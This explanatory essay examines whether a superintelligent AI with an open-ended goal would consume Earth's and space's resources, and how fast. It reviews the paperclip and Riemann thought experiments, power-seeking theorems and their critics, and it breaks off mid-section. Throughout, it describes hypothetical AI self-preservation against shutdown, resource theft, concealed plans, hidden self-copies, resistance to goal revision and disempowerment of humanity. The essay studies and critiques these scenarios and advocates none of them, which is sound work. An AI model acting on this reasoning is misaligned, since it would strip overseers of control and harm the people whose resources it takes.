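# Would a superintelligent system with an open-ended goal remake its whole environment, and how fast?

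## What exactly is the claim?

Writers on artificial intelligence have argued for a quarter of a century that a superintelligent system whose goal has no natural stopping point would eventually use all the matter and energy it could reach to pursue that goal. People would lose anything they value that the goal leaves out, such as farmland or their own lives. The claim does not assume that the system is malicious or malfunctioning. It involves a philosophical question about what an agent with a given goal has reason to do, and an engineering question about how fast such an agent could do it.

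### The terms

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Large companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not qualify either because they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. Planning and engineering are the abilities that matter most for the claim discussed here.

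A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, illustrates the difference with air travel. Passengers on a commercial flight buy tickets because they want to get to another city, not because they value the tickets themselves. People travelling for different reasons, such as a funeral or a sales conference, buy the same kind of ticket.

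That overlap is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. The usual formulation comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). "Resources" here includes matter, energy, space, computing power and anything else an agent can use to make or do things. "Want" describes what an agent's choices steer towards and doesn't imply felt desire. Bostrom compares this to filling out tax returns, which people with all sorts of aims do every year, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

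With an open-ended goal, such as being as rich as possible, more resources always help and no outcome completes the goal. A limited amount of resources can fulfil a satiable goal, such as catching the 8.15 train, either completely or so nearly that more aren't worth getting. A traveller already on the platform at 8.05 could slightly improve the odds by paying a taxi to wait outside in case of a cancellation, but the improvement isn't worth the fare. Whether a goal is satiable can therefore depend on what the agent must give up to get resources, as well as on the goal itself. Bostrom suggests that an agent with the modest aim of making 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to check its work if it gave up nothing by doing so.

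Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. On this view, a superintelligence could have a goal as silly as making paperclips. It might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, which is a finite task, or about calculating the decimals of pi, which is an open-ended one. The thesis is about what is possible, not about which goals real systems will have.

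A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own goal. Expected value is the worth of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added up. Given a choice between nine paperclips for certain and an even chance of twenty or none, a paperclip maximiser takes the gamble, because half of twenty is ten. Most people buying a kettle are not maximisers, since they settle for one that looks all right.

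Maximising and open-endedness are separate properties. A person who wants to be as rich as possible has an open-ended goal but may pursue it lazily, while a chess program may maximise its chance of winning a game that ends at checkmate. A maximiser pursues an instrumental goal only while it serves the final goal. Arbital points out that a chess program will seem protective of its pawns for most of a game, then give one away as soon as the sacrifice improves its chance of winning.

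### Two thought experiments

The paperclip maximiser is the better known of the two standard stories. In the version Bostrom published in 2003, a well-meaning team makes a bad mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and its top goal turns out to be making paperclips. It transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) starts the story in a factory, where an AI manages production with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and then larger and larger parts of the observable universe into paperclips.

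Paperclips suit the story because people have so little feeling about them. *Paperclip maximizer*, a page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits the first mention to a mailing-list post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It adds that Yudkowsky has since described the intended lesson differently from how most readers took it. In his account, the people in the original story had tried to give the system some other goal, rather than foolishly asking for paperclips, but its internal processes had settled on an arbitrary one.

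The second story concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still open when Bostrom wrote. In his version, an AI's final goal is to evaluate the hypothesis. It turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who once cared about the answer. All the damage comes from building the hardware, since the proof the designers asked for would be harmless.

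Writers usually credit this story to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. The 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* did so, describing a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky in slightly different words. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) told the story two years before that edition of the textbook, with the solar system as the raw material and without naming Minsky. The closest to first-hand evidence is in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler recalled a conversation from about 1990 with Minsky, who was then chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky had remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt, as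 a subgoal, converting the resources of the universe into computers. A 25-year-old memory is weak evidence, but it fits the textbook, and the idea is probably Minsky's. Someone else may have added the Riemann hypothesis.

Yudkowsky told the story partly to show what conditions the catastrophe requires. If the machine pursues the proof only because a person asked for it, killing that person defeats the purpose, and a machine that can rebuild the solar system can recognize this. The catastrophe requires the proof to be a final goal, perhaps the machine's only one, and Yudkowsky thought only spectacularly reckless builders would give a machine such a goal.

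The two machines also have different kinds of goals. It is much easier to see why the paperclip machine never stops, because no number of paperclips completes its goal, while a proof or disproof would appear to complete the second machine's.

### Five assertions in one

Both stories run several assertions together. Pulled apart, there are five:

1. More resources would serve the goal.
2. The agent would act to get them.
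3. It would go on without limit.
4. Nothing would stop it.
5. It would happen within a stated time.

Each can be false while the ones above it are true.

Whether more resources would help achieve a goal depends mostly on the goal. Arbital gives a sufficient condition for a goal to require every available joule of energy: for any plan, there is another plan that uses one more joule and has a higher expected value. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible meets this condition. An agent need not use every available joule if bounded effort within a bounded region of space and time would satisfy its goals, and if it also counts large side effects against a plan.

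An agent may have a use for resources and still not seek them. In Arbital's example, buying a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco is better than staying at home, but a traveller who can get there for $400 will ignore the expensive ticket. Showing that resources are useful is therefore not enough to show that an agent would seek them; one must also show that no plan without them does better. The agent may also care about something that taking the resources would destroy, as a person who loves a particular oak tree does not cut it down for timber. And it has to recognize that the resources would help. A program with no notion of itself as running on hardware has no reason to look for more hardware, though training could still reinforce looking for it if extra computing power kept leading to success.

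The claim that an agent would keep acquiring resources without limit is much stronger than the claim that it would start. Most people want more than they need to live on but far less than everything. An agent can stop because getting the next unit takes more effort than the unit is worth to it, and Bostrom grants that agents without technology that makes resources easy to gather and use may often find further acquisition not worthwhile. Impatience can also make an agent stop. An agent with a very high discount rate, the yearly rate at which it counts later results for less than earlier ones, has little reason to build something today that will only be useful in a century.

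The claim that nothing would stop the system depends on how powerful other agents are. Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition is about a superintelligent "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals or opposition, which can therefore set policy for the whole world by itself. Arbital likewise specifies a paperclip maximiser that is "initially unopposed". Bostrom wrote in 2012 that when there are other powerful agents, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

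The claim about speed depends on physical facts, such as how quickly factories can build more factories and how far apart the planets are. We can't learn these facts by reasoning about the system's goals.

The claim requires all five to hold, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. If, for illustration, each had a 90 per cent chance given that the earlier ones held, the claim would have a 59 per cent chance. All of this assumes that the system already has an open-ended goal. According to Arbital, instrumental convergence concerns the range of possible agents and is not a prediction of what any particular laboratory will build.

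### How much of the world, and how soon

The thought experiments differ greatly in scale. The machine in the second consumes the Earth in one version and the solar system in another, while Minsky's chess player aims for the universe.

The smallest scale is the Earth's surface: the land, the oceans, the air and as much of the crust as machines can mine. Nearly everything people care about is there, so the question of human survival doesn't depend on the larger scales. The solar system adds the other planets, the asteroids and the Sun's output, of which the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion. This larger scale also includes taking apart the whole Earth, down to its core.

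The next scale up is everything the system could reach. Bostrom describes self-replicating probes spreading in all directions, followed by a sphere of infrastructure that grows at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter out of range. *Superintelligence* estimates that even at the speed of light, a traveller could reach only about six billion galaxies.

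"Sooner or later" is as vague as "everything". A process that took ten thousand years would fit "eventually" but not "soon". In the 2003 paperclip story, the conversion starts with Earth and then moves into space, but the story gives no dates. Bostrom suggests in the same paper that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, not years, but that guess doesn't cover how long a superintelligence would take to convert anything.

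"How fast" refers to the time after a superintelligent system exists and is free to act, including any delays that other people or machines then impose. It excludes the years of research beforehand and any time the system spends under its makers' control, including any period in which, as Bostrom imagines, it hides its plans until nobody can resist them.

After that, much depends on the growth rate, because machines that build machines multiply. A quantity growing continuously at a rate g per year doubles every 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 7 per cent a year, the doubling time is 0.69/0.07, or about ten years. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million, which takes about two centuries at that rate. An industry that doubled every year would grow by the same factor in twenty years.

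The starting size matters less than one might expect, because starting a thousand times smaller adds only about ten doublings. The formula holds only while the growth rate stays constant, which it cannot do forever. Bostrom notes that the speed of light prevents an expansion through space from staying exponential. On a single planet, growth can reach its limit abruptly. An industry that covers half the usable land is one doubling away from covering all of it, even if its growth looked slow for the first few centuries.

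## Why would an open-ended goal call for ever more matter and energy?

The argument starts from goals that look harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives*, AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers are very careful, the robot will fight off anyone who tries to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

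### How the argument runs

More computing power would help the robot run its algorithms, and money would buy chess books and tutors. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, extends this reasoning to breaking into computers and robbing banks. Little of the reasoning depends on chess, because space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) help with almost any goal. A system that cares only about its goal also has no built-in concern for anyone it hurts in getting these resources. There are exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions.

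A system can have a goal without pursuing it as a maximiser would. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system will move towards maximising because inconsistent agents waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for each trip and ending up no better off. Omohundro expects the system to look for all weaknesses of this kind in itself, including those nobody has exploited yet, and to remove them where that doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom is more cautious about the related case of inconsistent beliefs. A clever bookmaker can take money from an agent that has them, but an agent that never bets loses little by keeping them.

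People often gather wealth to gain status, friends or mates. Bostrom gives two reasons why a superintelligence with no society to impress might still want more than the hardware needed to run its own mind. First, the value of a resource depends on the available technology, and mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Second, resources would become easier to get. Once self-replicating probes exist, the agent only has to build and launch one, and that probe's copies do the rest of the work. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were worth little.

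A discount rate doesn't necessarily end the expansion. Suppose a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 100 units fifty years later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the 100 units are worth about 9 at the time of launch, so a launch is worthwhile whether it happens next year or in a million years. At 10 per cent they are worth less than 1, and no launch is ever worthwhile. As Bostrom points out, the agent discounts the resources used in a far-off launch along with its returns, so whether the launch is worthwhile depends on how long the returns take to arrive, regardless of the launch date.

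Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On its page about instrumental convergence, they imagine a superintelligence that cares about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things, rather than a single silly goal. Most of these preferences might be satiable, like a person's need for oxygen. On another page, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they argue that adding one insatiable preference to any number of satiable ones makes the whole set insatiable.

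That is true but incomplete. A mixed set of preferences may also include a strong preference against using certain things, which a weak open-ended preference need not outweigh.

### Three motives

The most obvious reason to acquire more matter is that the goal itself may require it. Paperclips contain metal, so an agent trying to make as many as possible can use every additional tonne directly. This motive is weaker for some other goals. For example, a machine that calculates the digits of pi would use steel only to build something else.

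An agent can also use resources as a means to its goal, for computing power or a margin of safety. Bostrom describes an agent that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, such as its home planet. It could still harvest the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out better uses for that volume and defences to protect it. The returns diminish steeply: if a million paperclips depend on a plan, raising its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 9,000 paperclips on average, and the next step, to 99.99 per cent, adds 900. If the agent gives up almost nothing to get more resources, it may still take a great many such steps. Safety can also be a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, other things being equal, because less can go wrong in a week.

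The remaining motive is to keep resources from rivals. *Rational agents have universal drives* notes that an agent that moves first can use resources for longer and stop others from using them. Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on rival superintelligences, which might destroy the first one or force it to divide the universe with them. People matter to the agent, whatever the atoms in their bodies are worth, because they could build such a rival. They could do so at any time, so the agent faces a deadline it doesn't control.

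An agent can deny rivals a resource without using it up, for example by keeping them away from a mine without digging in it. The aim of denying resources to rivals also gives the agent little reason to keep expanding once no rival is possible. But it would have to be very sure that none could appear, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might keep building defences in case aliens arrive millions of years later.

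### What happens to the things a goal omits

An agent whose goal doesn't mention forests would still have a reason to clear them, because a standing forest is worth nothing to it and any use of the land that serves its goal at all is an improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to that of the two species of chimpanzee, both endangered. Hardly anyone wants to exterminate chimpanzees, and many people work to protect them. But people also want land and timber, and they can keep the land they already have and take the chimpanzees' land as well.

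Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized this idea as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world as a list of attributes that a person wants more of. All the attributes depend on the same limited resources, so increasing any of them uses some up. The person gives a machine a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine works towards the highest possible score on those.

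In one example, a system recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of these four quantities. The budget, which represents constraints such as users' limited attention, caps the sum of their squares at 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement.

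Suppose these two start at 2 each and the omitted pair at 6 each, for a total of 16. Some of the budget is still unused, so at first the machine can improve its score without reducing the omitted pair. If it then takes evenly from that pair, the total peaks at 20, when all four stand at 5. The machine continues because its own score is still rising. When its score is highest, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total has dropped to about 14.1, below the initial 16, while the machine's score has risen from 4 to about 14.1.

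The first theorem states that if the process settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If some omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed budget on an attribute included in the goal. That would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

The lowest possible value might still be tolerable. A second theorem gives the exact condition under which the person is sure to end up below any given level of value, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact. Loosely, this means that a big enough push in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the typical reason. The tenth unit of ad revenue matters less than the first, so more revenue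 can't keep making up for lost well-being. In the numbers above, the omitted attributes can't fall below zero, which limits the damage.

The theorems depend heavily on the shared budget. In the model, lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. In reality, attributes often compete less. For example, a dairy farmer who cares only about milk still has reason to feed the cows. The model also assumes that the machine gets as close to its optimum as possible and that nobody changes its goal during the process.

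Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing these assumptions can help. The person gains if the machine must hold the omitted attributes constant. Regularly revising the goal also helps, up to a point, as long as the machine moves slowly enough and destroys nothing needlessly. But revision works only if the machine doesn't obstruct it, and Omohundro expects most systems to protect their goals from change.

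### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled what an agent does with a place it doesn't care about. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The model's world has a finite number of regions, each in some state. At each time step the agent takes one action in every region. Some actions require the agent to assign resources, including machines and know-how, to that region. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones.

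The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The system picks a plan with the highest total of any feasible plan. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes that region's term in the sum.

The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that produces something new and may need resources to start, but causes no lasting loss of resources. Building solar panels is an example, because they take energy to make and later replace it.

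Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a "cheap lunch" and has enough spare resources to take it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one optimal plan then harvests the region, though an equally good plan may not. If the harvest also makes possible a plan elsewhere that beats everything the agent could do without it, they prove that every optimal plan harvests the region.

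The last theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δu be the largest difference the region's state can make to the agent's utility. If harvesting the region gains the agent more than Δu elsewhere, every optimal plan still harvests it.

"Harvests" means only that the agent takes at least one action in the region that produces new resources, so the theorems don't prove that it strips the region bare. To address that question, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a toy world in which each region is a row of bits, each of which starts as 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which scrambles it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

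If the agent is indifferent to one region, and the others contain enough 0s, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one. As long as two were left, burning one could let it turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. If the agent does care about the region, it burns or sets to 1 nearly every bit there. People who lived in the region and liked their particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it either way. The agent's concern for the region would protect them only if it valued the same things they do.

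Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the suggestion that a powerful agent would go off into space and ignore the Earth. The Earth's energy would still be worth taking, even though space may offer far more. They estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 100 million joules. The living matter therefore holds only about ten days' worth of sunlight, so over time the ground under a forest could supply far more energy than the wood. An agent with few machines might send them to richer places first, but that would only delay its use of the Earth.

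### A forest and some paperclips

For example, if clearing a forest uses 2 units of resources and yields 12, and each unit makes one paperclip, the net gain is 10 paperclips. An agent that values the standing forest at 5 paperclips would clear it, while one that values it at 15 would keep it. An agent indifferent to the forest would clear it for any net gain.

These numbers apply only if clearing the forest is safe. If there were a 50% chance that fire would destroy all the timber, the expected yield would be 6 and the expected gain 4, so even the agent that values the forest at 5 would keep it.

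They also assume that nobody resists. Defenders who raised the cost from 2 to 9 would cut the gain to 3.

The third assumption is constant returns, that the tenth extra unit is as useful as the first. If the first four units each made a whole paperclip but the other six each made a tenth of one, the gain would be 4.6 paperclips, and the system would again leave the forest standing.

Better technology has the opposite effect, because a fixed value protects the forest only until the gain from clearing it exceeds that value. If the same land yielded 20 units, the gain would be 18, and the agent that values the forest at 15 would clear it too.

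Neyer (2022) objects in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* that the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model leaves out ignorance, breakdowns and dependence on others. A real machine needs power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. It may not know exactly which ones, so it could destroy part of itself by stripping the wrong region for resources. Neyer, who worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, reports that getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably is very hard, and argues that looking after people might be the machine's safest course.

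In the comments on Neyer's essay, Richard Ngo replied that this was a good argument against suddenly killing everyone but not against gradually automating everyone away. Donald Hobson added that robots ten times slower than people would be enough if they were reliable. Neyer's point seems right while an agent depends on human industry. In the forest example, that dependence is an extra reason not to clear the forest, and it weakens as the agent learns to maintain itself.

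Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and is outside the world it acts on, and that the model can't show when a more limited agent would begin to behave this way. Philosophers have raised wider doubts. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, includes their paper among the results whose scope he questions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence thesis but suspects that it may predict little.

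### Would the computers come first?

*Prediction*, a post on LessWrong, argues that any AI beyond human control would turn the Earth into a giant computer before pursuing its actual goal. Its example is a "squiggle maximiser", a paperclip maximiser that makes an arbitrary shape instead of paperclips. Covering the Earth in squiggles with the first available technology would be a poor plan, because the reachable universe contains vastly more matter and better technology would let the AI reach more of it. The AI might also have a rival elsewhere. It would therefore use computing power to make itself more intelligent first, and might not make many squiggles for millions or even billions of years. The computers would kill life on Earth by taking up the space or giving off too much heat.

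Commenters disputed the details. One pointed out that a solid sphere is the hardest shape to cool because it has the least surface for its volume, so computers orbiting the Sun would work better. The reply was that only the Earth's surface would become computers, with the same result for living things. Another commenter expected a giant factory instead, arguing that intelligence has limited uses because no amount of it can beat a good chess player from a bad enough position. Bostrom also accepts that an agent may prefer less intelligence when intelligence takes a lot of resources. For example, once a sea squirt larva finds a suitable rock, it attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

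A more basic objection is that preparation has to end. An agent that wants paperclips but prepares forever makes none, which is the worst possible result by its own goal. Suppose it has ten years and can make one paperclip a year. Each year it spends building machines instead doubles its capacity. If it starts making paperclips at once, it makes 10. If it builds for eight years and produces for two, it makes 2⁸ × 2, or 512, but if it builds for all ten years, it makes none.

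Without a deadline, one more year of building always looks worthwhile, so there is no best date to switch to production, and an agent that kept choosing the better-looking option would never make a paperclip. In practice, growth slows as matter runs out, and the agent should switch once another year of building would add less than a year of production. A high discount rate would bring that date forward. One commenter raised this point, and the reply on *Prediction* conceded that the argument may not hold in every such case.

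When an agent with an open-ended goal switches its machines from computing to making paperclips, it frees no space for anyone else, because the machines still occupy the ground. An agent whose goal is a single proof may stop expanding. Suppose the proof would take 100 years on existing computers, and the agent can double its hardware every year and wants the answer as soon as possible. After six years of building, the proof would take about another year and seven months. A seventh year of building would shorten that by only about nine months, less than the year it takes, so the agent would stop at 64 times the original hardware.

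Some agents might never make the switch, because they have come to value the preparation itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models an agent whose faulty reward gives it a large amount, M, for reaching the real goal and a little for reaching a useful stepping stone. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is low. If it stays on the stepping stone, it averages M/20 per step, and the policy that maximises this average stays there permanently. Under the true reward, that policy scores −1 per step, the lowest score in the model. If the stepping stone were computing hardware, such an agent would keep building computers and never make a paperclip.

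## What do the theorems about power-seeking prove?

The Benson-Tilsen and Soares model assumes the agent's goal is known. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked more generally what the best way of pursuing a goal usually looks like when nobody knows what the goal is. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on the model in that paper.

### States, rewards and power

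The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. It describes the world as a finite list of states, such as the positions in a board game. At each time step the agent picks an action. The current state and the action determine the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. Modellers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which is a state the agent can never leave.

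A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. A γ close to 1 means a low discount rate, which gives distant rewards more weight. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

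They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they work out how well an optimal agent could do from there under each of many reward functions, and take the average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The factor at the front turns a total into an average per step. Without it, the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

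Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has shut down collects one random number forever, which averages 1/2, so the power of shutdown is 1/2. An agent that can immediately settle in the better of two states gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With four states to choose from, the average is 4/5.

The measure of power depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power.

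### What "most" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues had to define what "most" of them means. For each reward function, they list every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They say that action A is better than action B for most reward functions if, in every list, A is better in at least as many rearrangements as B is. This is a weak sense of "most" because it allows ties. When A offers strictly more useful options, they also prove that in at least one list, A is better in more rearrangements than B is.

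The proof relies on swapping rewards. For example, an agent in a corridor can choose between two rooms on the left and three on the right, and will stay forever in the room it picks. If the best room is on the left, swapping the rewards of the two left-hand rooms with those of two right-hand rooms puts the best room on the right. Every arrangement of rewards in which left is better therefore has its own counterpart in which right is better, so left can't be better in more than half of the arrangements.

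### The two main results

The first main result is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, the first action tends to lead to more power and tends to be the best choice, whatever the value of γ. The copy must match state for state, and the agent must have no other route to the states involved. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments are this symmetrical.

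The second result applies to more environments but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents ignore any reward they collect only on the way to where they end up. They tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run situations, so they tend not to stay for ever in any particular state if there are several others. They may pass through most states, but they can't leave shutdown, so they tend to avoid entering it.

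For example, suppose such an agent can stay for ever in a workshop, a library, a greenhouse or shutdown, and the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible assignments, so in the other 18, or three quarters, the agent does better by not shutting down. With a hundred states instead of four, the share would be 99 per cent. The library is also best in only a quarter of the assignments, so the agent has no general tendency to go there.

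Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is just to the player's left, moving left ends the game, while thousands of long-run situations remain open to a player who survives. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, though few of those ways resemble the game's real scoring.

However, the definition of power doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one small environment from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal two times out of three. The more powerful state is a detour for most goals, just as a big railway junction offers many destinations but is out of the way for most passengers.

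### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

Resources and other agents don't appear in the theorems. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from the theorems to conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They add that they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why seeking power would disempower others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

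The theorems are relevant to two of the five assertions. They prove that an optimal agent often has reason to keep its options open, which is related to the assertion that it would act to get resources. They also prove that it often has reason to resist shutdown, which is relevant to whether anything would stop it, but they don't prove that its resistance would succeed. They prove nothing about how fast it would acquire resources or whether it would do so without limit.

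The theorems also assume that the agent sees the whole state of the world and acts perfectly. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, such as choosing the best of a few random plans. These methods only have to be "retargetable", meaning that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect them to other outcomes. Turner also shows that when more power is at stake, a larger share of the settings lead to power-seeking.

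In the dissertation's introduction, Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The dissertation's theorems do not prove this. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent would probably pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these are separate claims and that the case for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger one:

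- **Goal Realization:** certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

Thorstad uses money as an example. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, since money would help with many goals, but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't find the idea appealing.

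The three claims roughly match the first three of the five assertions: that resources would serve the goal, that the agent would act to get them, and that it would keep acquiring them without limit. The third match is the loosest, because an agent could disempower humanity long before it ran out of matter to take.

The best reply to Thorstad is that a paperclip maximiser has none of the scruples that stop him from robbing a bank. This is true, but the reply assumes that someone will build an agent that cares very little about people, or not at all. Thorstad doubts that flawed training would produce goals that bad. Whether it would depends on how AI systems learn.

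### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems address the wrong question. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Power in this model is also just the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that gains it might only be getting better able to save the whales or drink green tea. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown, but Turner and colleagues don't argue that they would.

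The case for this link is stronger. People control the off switch, so an agent that wants to keep running has a lasting reason to reduce their control over it. It is less clear how much control it would need to take away. Hiding a few copies of itself on distant computers might be enough, and people would still run nearly everything else.

The second objection is a counterexample in which Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely among them, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep, but it can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states, alongside the workshop, the library and the greenhouse. If all the rewards differ, the best of the 100 states is in Dreamland in 97 per cent of the rearrangements. The reasoning that led the agent to avoid shutdown now leads it to enter Dreamland and stay there.

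Defenders of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but then offering every agent a Dreamland would be an easy solution to the danger. Or they could object that an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection but points out that it gives up the method of counting states, which the conclusion about shutdown also depends on.

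The best defence of counting states is probably that modellers can't divide the world into states however they like. If each state is a physical arrangement of matter, an agent that controls a galaxy can reach far more states than one confined to a single computer, because it could fill the galaxy with such computers. More power would then mean more reachable states again, but we still couldn't infer from that what an agent is likely to want.

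Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give a robber's values. If blackmailing her (−150) and murdering her (−500) are also possible, helping her is best in only a quarter of the rearrangements, the same share as for shutdown in the four-state example. It doesn't follow that Thorstad is 75 per cent likely to commit a crime, or that avoiding one is a matter of luck. Adding more crimes to the list would lower the share of rearrangements in which helping is best, without making Thorstad more likely to commit any of them.

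Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only without other information, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. But they add that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. On this reading, the theorems are about how small a share of reward functions would be safe. They can't show how likely designers are to choose one of those, which is an empirical question.

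### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what the agent would probably do. Gallow gives each complete way the world could turn out a random number for how well it satisfies the agent. No outcome is favored in advance, and knowing one outcome's number doesn't help predict another's. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected value.

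Such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer one of any two acts as the other. If it had to choose between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, it would be equally likely to do either. Gallow finds three biases in more complicated choices.

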